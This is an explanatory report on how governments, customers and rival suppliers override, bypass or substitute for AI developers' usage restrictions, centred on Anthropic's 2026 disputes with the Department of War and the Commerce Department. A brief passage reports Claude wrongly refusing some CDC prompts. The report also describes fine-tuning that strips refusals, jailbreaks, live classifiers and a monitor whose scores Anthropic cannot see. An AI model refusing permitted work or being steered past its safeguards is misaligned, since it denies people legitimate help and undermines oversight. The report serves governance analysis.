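# How Developers' Restrictions on AI Models Are Overridden or Bypassed

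## The path from a developer's restriction to actual use

Companies that develop AI models restrict what the models may be used for and who may have them. A developer might forbid using its model to design weapons, for example, withhold it from customers in certain countries, or offer it only to a selected group. Other parties usually also influence how the model is actually used, including governments, business partners, cloud companies, resellers and people who hold copies of the model. Some of them can make the developer change a restriction, and some can bypass it.

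A police analyst might ask an AI model for a report every morning on a named woman, without her knowledge, covering where her phone has been, what she has posted and whom she has met. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers the company's Claude models, prohibits this. Users may not track a person's location, movements, online activities or associations without consent, even in police investigations or with data that someone collected earlier. The same police force may still use Claude for legal research, because the ban applies to the use rather than the profession. Anthropic does not list a warrant among the exceptions, so the analyst's request could be lawful and still break the rules. The current wording took effect on November 12, 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) lists surveillance among the areas where the company had seen new patterns of misuse over the past year.

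### From training to the end user

The path starts with training. An AI model is a large network of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly those units connect. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, divides training into two phases. Pre-training exposes the model to enormous amounts of data for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the result, partly by rewarding desirable answers and penalising undesirable ones. The model can learn to refuse requests like the analyst's during this second phase.

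Fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse requests. It is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A hospital might use it to make a model better with radiological images, and somebody else might use it to remove the refusals. Researchers have tried to make downloadable models resistant to fine-tuning that removes refusals, but according to the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, fewer than 100 examples can reverse their techniques.

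A usage policy consists of contract terms that list what customers may not use a model for. It depends on the actions a developer can take against customers who break it. Anthropic, for example, may warn the customer or slow down, suspend or close the account. OpenAI (2026), in a letter on Amnesty International's website, treats policy-level restrictions and model-level safeguards as separate layers. The two need not match, so a model may answer a question that the contract forbids or refuse one that the contract allows.

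The developer then decides how to release the model. It can keep the weights on servers it controls and let customers send requests over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Customers receive answers but have no access to the weights. This arrangement also lets the developer run live filters, separate programs that check requests and answers as they pass and block the ones they flag. Anthropic runs such filters and lets customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for looser ones.

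The alternative is an open-weight release, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the developer then has no central place from which to monitor use, and that users can switch off any safety tool outside the model. The licence can still include a usage policy, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares several such licences. A breach of the terms for Meta's Llama 4 triggers termination, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reserves the right to restrict use, but neither penalty removes the downloaded weights from the analyst's computer.

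Structured access lies between an open API and a public download. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes it as controlled access for a limited set of users. A developer that thinks a model is too dangerous for general sale may offer it only to a few selected partners. A government can also step in at about this point, by testing the model before release or requiring a licence before foreigners get it.

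Cloud companies sell access to models alongside computing and storage, so a customer's contract and bills may come from the cloud company rather than the developer. The customer might be a software firm that builds a product for police forces and adds its own standing instructions to the model. The end user, here the analyst, may not know whose model writes the morning report. On paper, the developer's rule still applies at every step, since Anthropic applies its policy to people who reach Claude through clouds, authorised resellers and other firms' products. But *Position is Power* (2025), a study of those standing instructions, describes an "accountability horizon", where each organisation sees the instructions it added and is often unaware of everyone else's.

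Real deployments are more complicated than this sequence. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used public documents to trace relationships among about 9,700 organisations and concluded that the industry is better described as a network than as a line. One company can train models, rent out computers and sell finished applications at the same time. There may therefore be several routes to the same model, each involving different people. Each extra stage on a route gives someone another chance to refuse, but a user who is refused on one route may be able to take another.

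### Ways past a refusal

A veto point is a stage at which one actor's refusal is enough to stop a use or a release. Suppose only one cloud company sells a model in some country, and its lawyers reject a police force's request to use it. That refusal is a veto. If a second company starts selling the model and agrees to the request, the first company's refusal no longer stops the police from using it.

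An override occurs when an actor with authority or bargaining power makes the developer drop or change a restriction. For example, an interior ministry might threaten to cancel all of the developer's government contracts unless police may use the model to track suspects. If the developer rewrites its terms, analysts can then make such requests openly.

In a bypass, the restriction formally remains in place, but the user reaches the restricted model or use by another route. For example, a police force that the developer has refused might borrow the account of a marketing firm that doesn't ask why. The developer may well believe that the restriction is working.

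Substitution means that a user who is refused a capability gets it from another supplier. For example, if a developer refuses to let a police force use its model to track a woman, the force can buy the tracking from a competitor. The first developer has kept to its principles, but a police analyst still receives a record of the woman's movements every morning.

These cases need different remedies. Better identity checks would have caught the borrowed account, but they would not have addressed the ministry's threat or the competitor's sale.

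Handover is the moment a product passes into an environment the supplier can no longer see or control. For example, if a developer installs a copy of its model on a police server with no outside connection, its engineers will not learn what an analyst types into it.

At that moment the developer gives up runtime control, the ability to monitor, block or switch off a system while someone is using it. If the model had stayed on the developer's own servers, a filter could have flagged the third morning report and the developer could have suspended the account by midday. Because the copy is on the police server, the developer can only contact the police with questions or requests.

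Outsiders can't always tell whether a restriction has been overridden. Anthropic's policy allows contracts that tailor restrictions to a government customer's public mission and legal powers, if the company judges the remaining safeguards adequate. A police force with such a contract might make the analyst's request without breaking any rule. This would be an override if Anthropic had agreed to the contract under threat, but not if it had agreed freely, and the wording could be the same in either case.

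### Pressure in both directions

A government may try to make a developer loosen its restrictions or tighten them. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recounts how the Pentagon demanded terms permitting "all lawful use" of Claude while Anthropic held on to two prohibitions. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required licences before any foreign person could have Anthropic's two most advanced models, an episode that Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) examine at length in *Sovereign by necessity?*. Both count as attempts at an override, because an order to sell to fewer people displaces the developer's decision just as much as an order to permit more uses.

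The underlying dispute is over who should decide how AI is used. States have a fair complaint about private vetoes. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes the risk that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service will change what a military can decide in practice. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI accepts much of this and argues that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should settle how governments use AI. In the same document, OpenAI warns that powerful AI in any government's hands risks concentrating power, and lists uses it will not support, including mass domestic surveillance. These positions are compatible only while the institutions work. If the law permits the analyst's request and no court or legislature is paying attention, the developer's refusal may be the woman's only protection.

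Large companies, like governments, can put this kind of pressure on developers. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that large enterprise customers can have notable influence over the companies that supply their models and infrastructure, while ordinary users mostly have influence only as a group. A restriction that holds against a small software firm may therefore not hold against a large customer.

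### Four questions

Four questions bring out what happened in any dispute of this sort:

- Who could refuse?
- Who could overrule the refusal or avoid it?
- What could the supplier see?
- What could it still stop?

Developers can often prevent fewer uses than their contracts suggest, because a right to refuse matters little if the user has another way to get the same result. The user may be able to override the restriction, bypass it, or switch to a substitute. Which of these is possible depends on the user, since a ministry has means that a marketing firm lacks.

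A supplier's ability to monitor how its model is used is separate from its ability to stop that use. A cloud seller might be unable to read a customer's encrypted requests but still be able to close the account. A developer might receive full logs a month late, under a contract that gives it no right to suspend service. OpenAI's principles provide for some highly sensitive government settings where its own visibility "may appropriately be limited". A supplier that cannot monitor use has to rely on safeguards it built in beforehand, on someone else's oversight, or on the customer's word.

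### What older technologies can and cannot show

Suppliers of dual-use technology, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, have faced these questions for decades. Sellers of nuclear reactors, spyware and satellite links have all had to worry about what a powerful buyer would do with their products. They often asked for an end-use assurance, a buyer's promise about what it will use the technology for. Enough time has passed in these older cases to find out whether buyers kept their promises, while most of the AI cases are only a few months or years old.

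Woodward and Rogoyski discuss two precedents that show different ways control can fail. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge was copied anyway, through academic publications and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled the rules. With GPS, the United States kept runtime control because it ran the satellites. It degraded the civilian signal for years, and even after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny service in a crisis. Other powers, including allies, responded by building substitutes, spending tens of billions of dollars in total on Galileo in Europe, BeiDou in China and a restored GLONASS in Russia.

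Physical goods are a weaker guide because every additional reactor needs a site, fuel and engineers, whereas a second copy of a model's weights costs almost nothing. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likewise contrasts fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, with models, which spread cheaply after release. Running the copy does cost money. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that nationally controlled computing for government and critical-infrastructure workloads costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is far less than the billions needed to train a frontier model, and not much for a state, though it is a lot for a police force.

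Copying a model is also hard to detect. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) explains that inspectors have long concentrated on the production of fissile material because uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing give off detectable emissions or need large, visible plants. Turning that material into a weapon can take place in a small laboratory. In this respect, copying a file from one disk to another is more like the laboratory work than the production of fissile material. Some researchers would monitor advanced chips instead, as the closest AI equivalent to uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports the objections that chips are harder to detect because they emit no radiation and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

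Hatz still defends the comparison because learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. Her defence also holds for the narrower question of restrictions, provided we distinguish models that run only on the developer's servers from models whose weights have left them. The developer can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, which no seller of a finished reactor can do. Once the weights have left, the developer is in a weaker position than the reactor's seller, who at least knows how many reactors there are and where they are.

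## Claude and the US Department of War

Before its dispute with the US military, Anthropic supplied versions of Claude to the Department of War (the Department of Defense's name for itself since September 2025) or to one of its main contractors. The customer ran them on systems Anthropic could not access. Anthropic kept two rules about what the military could do with the model, and in February 2026 the Department told it to drop both. When Anthropic refused, the government cut it off from defence work and tried to cut it off from all other federal work.

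The fullest account of these events is in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27. She had both sides' emails, draft contracts and sworn statements, and she set out the undisputed facts separately. A month later, a federal appeals court ruled for the government under a different law.

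### From first use to "all lawful uses"

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Department started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The Department's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects, and in July 2025 the Department's AI office signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years.

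Military users already had looser rules than the public. By January 2026, the usage policy for the Department's platform partners allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model might pick a target, decide that it qualifies for attack and launch the strike itself. Anthropic received its clearance while both bans were in force, and Judge Lin found that the Department did not then regard the bans as a security risk.

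The disagreement began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the Department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Between December 4, 2025 and March 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued the matter by email with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, and the two exchanged draft contract language.

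Amodei had a different main reason for each ban. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, an objection that a better model could resolve. His objection to mass surveillance was partly about reliability too, since Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, but it was mainly about the law. AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a promise to permit "all lawful uses" could allow surveillance that is legal only because legislators had not thought of it.

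On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all of the Department's contracts for AI services. A practical argument for a standard clause is that an officer planning an operation with tools from five suppliers cannot easily check each step against five lists of forbidden uses, and already has to obey the law.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives on February 24. He told them that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were "understandable". He added that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power over" it. Anthropic had until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to agree to all lawful uses of Claude.

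Hegseth named two possible penalties for refusing. The Department could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Department, anyone affiliated with the Department, or any other agency. Or it could invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence, and compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile because, as Judge Lin pointed out, using the Act would have meant that the company was essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger to national security.

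The threat to use the Defense Production Act was the more direct attempt to override Anthropic's restrictions, since an order under the Act would have replaced the company's decision with a legal command. It is less clear what an order would have changed in practice, because the Department already had working copies of Claude and the two bans existed only in contracts. An order would have mattered more for later models, which Anthropic could otherwise have declined to deliver. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so the courts never had to decide whether the Act can force a developer to give up its usage policy.

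Amodei answered publicly on February 26. He accepted that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation. But he said the company could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Department wanted. He had also offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Those terms would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using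 Claude to write its advertisements. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

The justification came afterwards, in a memo from Michael dated March 2 that set out the risk. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin found this hard to reconcile with his description of a hostile company two days earlier, and concluded that the government might quietly have made a deal after publicly punishing Anthropic. Hard bargaining might explain the inconsistency, but it is not a purpose for which the law allows a designation.

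The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies began removing Claude within days, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask about the measures. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stood, it would lose at least half of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026.

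### What was left of three layers of protection

Judge Lin described three layers of protection on the public version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, runs live safeguards while people use it, and requires users to agree to a usage policy. Running a model on the Department's systems affected each layer differently.

The effects of training are in a model's weights, so they remain wherever the model is deployed. For example, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic has disabled Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and trains it to follow a constitution, a set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. A copy of Claude on a classified network keeps these tendencies even if Anthropic has no further contact with the customer.

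Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a Claude model once it has been deployed. It cannot send out a correction as a software firm would, because changing the model's behaviour means training a replacement. The Department and outside cloud providers test each new model before approving it, using prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing the answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. The Department can therefore reject any change to the model, and Anthropic cannot block what the Department does with the model it already has.

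A model's training can block government users, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found in 2025 when Claude refused some of its prompts. The D.C. Circuit relied on the fact that restrictions built into Claude had blocked government users more than once. However, the CDC was using the commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic had not blocked the agency deliberately. Once the company learned of the problem, it worked with its partners to make the model usable for the CDC's work. Because the refusals were accidental and Anthropic helped remove them, they are poor evidence that it could maintain its restrictions against a determined military customer.

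Claude Gov keeps very little of the protection that live safeguards provide in the commercial version, where they can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene. It has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block an answer or change what the model does. If somebody used Claude Gov to compile files on thousands of Americans, the monitor might give every prompt a high score without anyone at Anthropic knowing.

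The usage policy remained in force only as a contract. It was the only one of the three layers that expressly contained the two bans. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce the policy technologically and could not directly see how the Department used the model. The contractual link was also indirect, because it was the Department's platform partners who had agreed to the policy. Anthropic would have had to learn of a breach from a partner, a journalist or the Department before it could act. It could then have complained, gone to court or withheld its next model, but the existing copy would have kept running.

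The war with Iran began on February 28, the day after Hegseth's post, while the phase-out still allowed the Department to use Claude. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) describes how Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in that strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web, 2026).

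Amodei added that a human makes the final decision. A strike that a human ordered would probably fall outside the ban on lethal autonomous warfare, whatever Claude had contributed. But that depends on whether the human really makes the decision. An officer who approves hundreds of targets in a day might study each file or click through a list, and a supplier that cannot see the prompts cannot tell which. Press reports citing US officials attribute the Minab strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

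An unnamed Anthropic executive once asked a software vendor that supports the Department about the use of Claude in an operation, and Michael later cited the conversation as a sign of hostility. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about law, morality or whether Claude could do the job. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection. A developer that has no technical means of seeing how its model is used has to ask, and in this case asking gave the customer a reason to distrust the developer.

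### The argument about an "operational veto"

Michael's four-page memo contained the government's original case. Its most alarming claim was that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if the company thought the Department had crossed one of Anthropic's limits. Anthropic answered with sworn statements from its chief science officer and its head of public sector work, who explained why the company cannot access a deployed model. The government offered no contrary evidence and stopped relying on the claim.

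The government relied instead on what Anthropic could do before delivery. Its lawyers warned in court papers that the company might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter" a future model to reflect Anthropic's moral and policy judgments. Michael had used "operational veto" to describe the contract terms, which restricted the military beyond what the law required. Together, these arguments imply that a supplier refused a veto in the contract could still train one into the model.

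Part of this argument has considerable merit. Tests sample a model's behaviour in situations that the testers thought of, and a war will produce others. Anthropic openly trains Claude to weigh helpfulness against harm, so an officer might discover during an operation that the model weighs them differently. This could happen without anyone at Anthropic acting in bad faith. At the oral argument in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

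Anthropic replied that the Department already had the protection it needed. The Department tests every model, decides when to install a new one, and can keep the old one if it dislikes the replacement. It had also audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing. If the Department still had doubts, it could stop buying Claude under ordinary procurement rules, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

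Judge Lin's more basic objection was that any developer could secretly shape a model before delivery, even one that accepts every term the Department of War (DoW) proposes. Accepting an "all lawful uses" clause does not change a model's weights or make them easier to inspect. The government's lawyers supported her point when they wrote in a filing that the risk existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation simply by accepting the Department's terms on February 27. That left distrust as the only reason for singling out Anthropic, and in her view the distrust came from the company's public criticism.

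Anthropic's best defence was to prove that it posed no threat to military operations, which required admitting and proving that it could not see or stop anything the military did with Claude.

Anthropic came closest to a real veto when it proposed a way to handle exceptions to its bans. By Michael's account of a meeting on December 4, 2025, the company wanted the Department to call it in real time whenever the Department needed an exception. Michael saw this as a demand for an approval role in the chain of command, which a military would understandably refuse to give a supplier. Judge Lin saw it as an offer to relax the policy. Both descriptions fit, but even if the Department had accepted, Anthropic could have refused only the uses that officers chose to call about.

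### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, so two courts judged the same events. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers the Department's national security systems, and companies can challenge a designation under it in an ordinary federal trial court. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which requires all challenges to be filed in the D.C. Circuit. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, described the 2018 Act as rarely used. Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9.

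On March 26 Judge Lin suspended the measures before her but left the Department free to move to other AI suppliers by lawful means. On April 8, however, a panel of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act, in an order that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains vital technology during a war.

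| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | Northern District of California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotaging, maliciously adding unwanted functions to, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotaging, maliciously adding unwanted functions to, extracting data from, or otherwise manipulating a product |
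| Free speech | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it | The Department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice and a hearing first | Prompt notice and a later chance to object were enough |
| Outcome | Anthropic won most of its claims | Anthropic lost, 2 to 1 |

Judge Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts. Congress had passed it out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Department's own instructions referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". A company that argues openly about its contract did not fit that description. Hegseth had also skipped a required step. The law allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and he wrote that none were, but did not discuss any.

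Judge Lin based her finding on free speech largely on the government's own words. Hegseth had announced the punishment in a post about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael wrote in his memo that the company's risk level rose as it took its case to the press. The ban on commercial activity between Anthropic and military contractors was easier to decide because the government conceded that no statute authorised it. She rejected one of Anthropic's main claims, that the President had violated the separation of powers.

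The D.C. Circuit majority, Katsas and Rao, read the 2018 Act differently. The Act refers to "any person", whereas section 3252 refers to "an adversary", and it covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow it. Neither definition requires a bad motive, and the majority focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, a developer that trains its model to refuse certain tasks may be a supply chain risk even if it announces every refusal in advance.

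Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called the designation a "spectacular overreach" at oral argument, dissented. In the passages of her opinion that CCIA quotes, she interpreted the same words in light of the law's history and nearby terms in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously". She concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" and subversive acts "carried out through deceptive means". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary wrongly reports that she thought Anthropic met the definition.

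Henderson also wrote that, under the majority's reading, any other supplier would become a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" that the Department considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that ordinary licence terms could now expose contractors to exclusion. CCIA has members to protect, but its concern follows from the text. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to different threats.

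The two readings of the statutes can both be right because the statutes are worded differently. The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile, since one court saw the dispute as punishment for speech and the other saw it as a customer rejecting a supplier's terms. Judge Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot change a deployed model, while the D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic decides how the model behaves before deployment. Both points are true, and the courts disagree about which should concern a military customer.

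The D.C. Circuit and Judge Lin also described the questioned military operation differently. The D.C. Circuit described a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in the operation, which left the Department unsure that the model would perform as needed. Judge Lin described a single question that had no further consequences. Her account is more detailed, but the D.C. Circuit majority could find a risk of obstruction even if none had occurred.

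On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on November 20. In the meantime the exclusion under the 2018 Act stands. It can keep Anthropic out of the Department's contracts and subcontracts, but it does not support the wider ban on contractors' private dealings with the company.

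### What rival suppliers accepted

The Department could buy from another company without waiting for either court. OpenAI, which had earlier dropped its own ban on military use, announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to an internal memo published by the news site The Information, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". His judgment should be discounted because he was writing about a competitor on the day he lost a major customer, but the safety layer is still the most relevant part of the deal here.

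If OpenAI ran the layer's filters on its own servers and its own staff could change them, it would keep runtime control that Anthropic lacked. If the filters sat inside a classified network and sent nothing out, OpenAI would see about as little as Anthropic did with its risk scores. OpenAI's national security principles permit either arrangement because they allow for limited visibility. They also prohibit mass domestic surveillance, which puts OpenAI's stated position close to the one over which Anthropic lost its contract.

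A company can hold that position and still sign an "all lawful uses" clause if it believes that mass domestic surveillance is already illegal. On that view, the clause rules out such surveillance only as long as the law does. Anthropic wanted a ban that would still apply if the law changed or government lawyers interpreted it loosely.

*Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June 2026 barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that warfighters depend on without the government's prior approval. The memo appears to cover developers that can still switch off a model or tighten its filters, because doing either could count as disabling or modifying it. Together with the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the memo gives suppliers to the US military a reason to avoid having strong controls at all, since a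 developer that could actually stop a use of its model would fit Henderson's phrase "willing and able" better than Anthropic did.

Suppliers outside the United States are not necessarily in a stronger position. Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A European developer that refused a military use would have no regulator to turn to and could rely only on its contract.

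### What the refusal achieved

Despite the government's enormous bargaining power, Anthropic never signed the clause, which granted a permission the company thought wrong. In that limited sense, the attempted override failed. The refusal also revealed facts that would probably have stayed in private contracts, including the terms on offer, the absence of any off switch, and a risk monitor that its maker cannot read.

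The Department substituted other suppliers' AI models for Anthropic's over about seven months. In September its chief technology officer said that about 90% of the classified AI workload had moved off Anthropic and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. Judge Lin's order would not have prevented the substitution, since she accepted that the Department may choose any AI supplier it likes. Meanwhile, several agencies were discussing or beginning to use Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, so the government never fully rejected the company.

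The bans may have had some force while they lasted, since the Department spent months negotiating over them. Its officials would have had little reason to do so if they had felt free to ignore the bans. Contractors' lawyers read usage policies, and a cautious one might have turned down a project because of what Anthropic's policy prohibited, though such decisions leave little public record.

Neither side pointed to a case in which one of the two bans stopped the Department from doing something it wanted to do with Claude, and no such case is otherwise known. The Department kept using the model during the phase-out, including at the start of a war, and Anthropic's chief executive could not find out whether Claude had helped to select a school as a target. Anthropic publicly refused to lift the bans and lost a contract worth up to $200 million, but it could not show that it had prevented any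 use.

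## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a licence. The government wanted more restrictions than Anthropic did, unlike in the dispute with the Department of War, when it had wanted fewer. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. The public did not get Fable 5 back until July 1.

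### Two versions of one model

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier, on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. The White House had objected in April to more partners getting an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the general public with much stronger safeguards, meant to keep people from using the most dangerous of those abilities.

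Fable 5's restrictions relied heavily on live filters called classifiers, which Anthropic set to block many probably harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Anthropic calls these probably harmless blocked requests a safety margin. A programmer with an innocent question about a bug might therefore be refused, but someone who got slightly past the classifiers would probably still reach only harmless material.

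A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. Some jailbreaks reach only into the safety margin, some unlock one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic reported in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also thought someone would probably find one eventually.

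### The "is-informed" letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what US companies may send abroad. The regulations let BIS privately inform a single company that it needs a licence for something that did not need one before. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment. The letters usually concern particular customers, in China for example, that may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction.

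The letter to Anthropic was far broader. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it did not comply. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and its report appears in News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

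Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

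The order applied to foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. Foreign persons include a Canadian engineer at Anthropic on a work visa, but not citizens or lawful permanent residents. The company therefore needed a licence before some of its own staff could use models they might have helped to build.

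Lutnick gave no reason for the order's breadth. A worldwide rule closes one gap, since a Russian intelligence officer could open an account from almost anywhere.

### How an order about foreigners reached everyone

The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A customer's account may include a payment card and an email address, but neither establishes citizenship, and a single business account may serve thousands of people. If Anthropic had kept the models running only for Americans, any session might have been an unlicensed export. Anthropic disabled both models within hours and left its other models available.

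The Commerce Department could not shut off the models itself. It depended on Anthropic's runtime control, which was much stronger than in the military case because the models ran on servers where Anthropic or its cloud partners could cut off access. Anthropic also kept customer data from Fable for 30 days to study jailbreaks, despite customer complaints. If customers had run Fable on their own isolated systems, as the Department of War ran Claude Gov, Anthropic could have complied with the letter only for future deliveries. Keeping models on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control is the best way for the developer to enforce its own restrictions, but it also lets a government impose other restrictions through the developer.

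Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). They concluded that Europe needed its own alternative, as European governments had concluded about GPS.

### Amazon's part in the alarm

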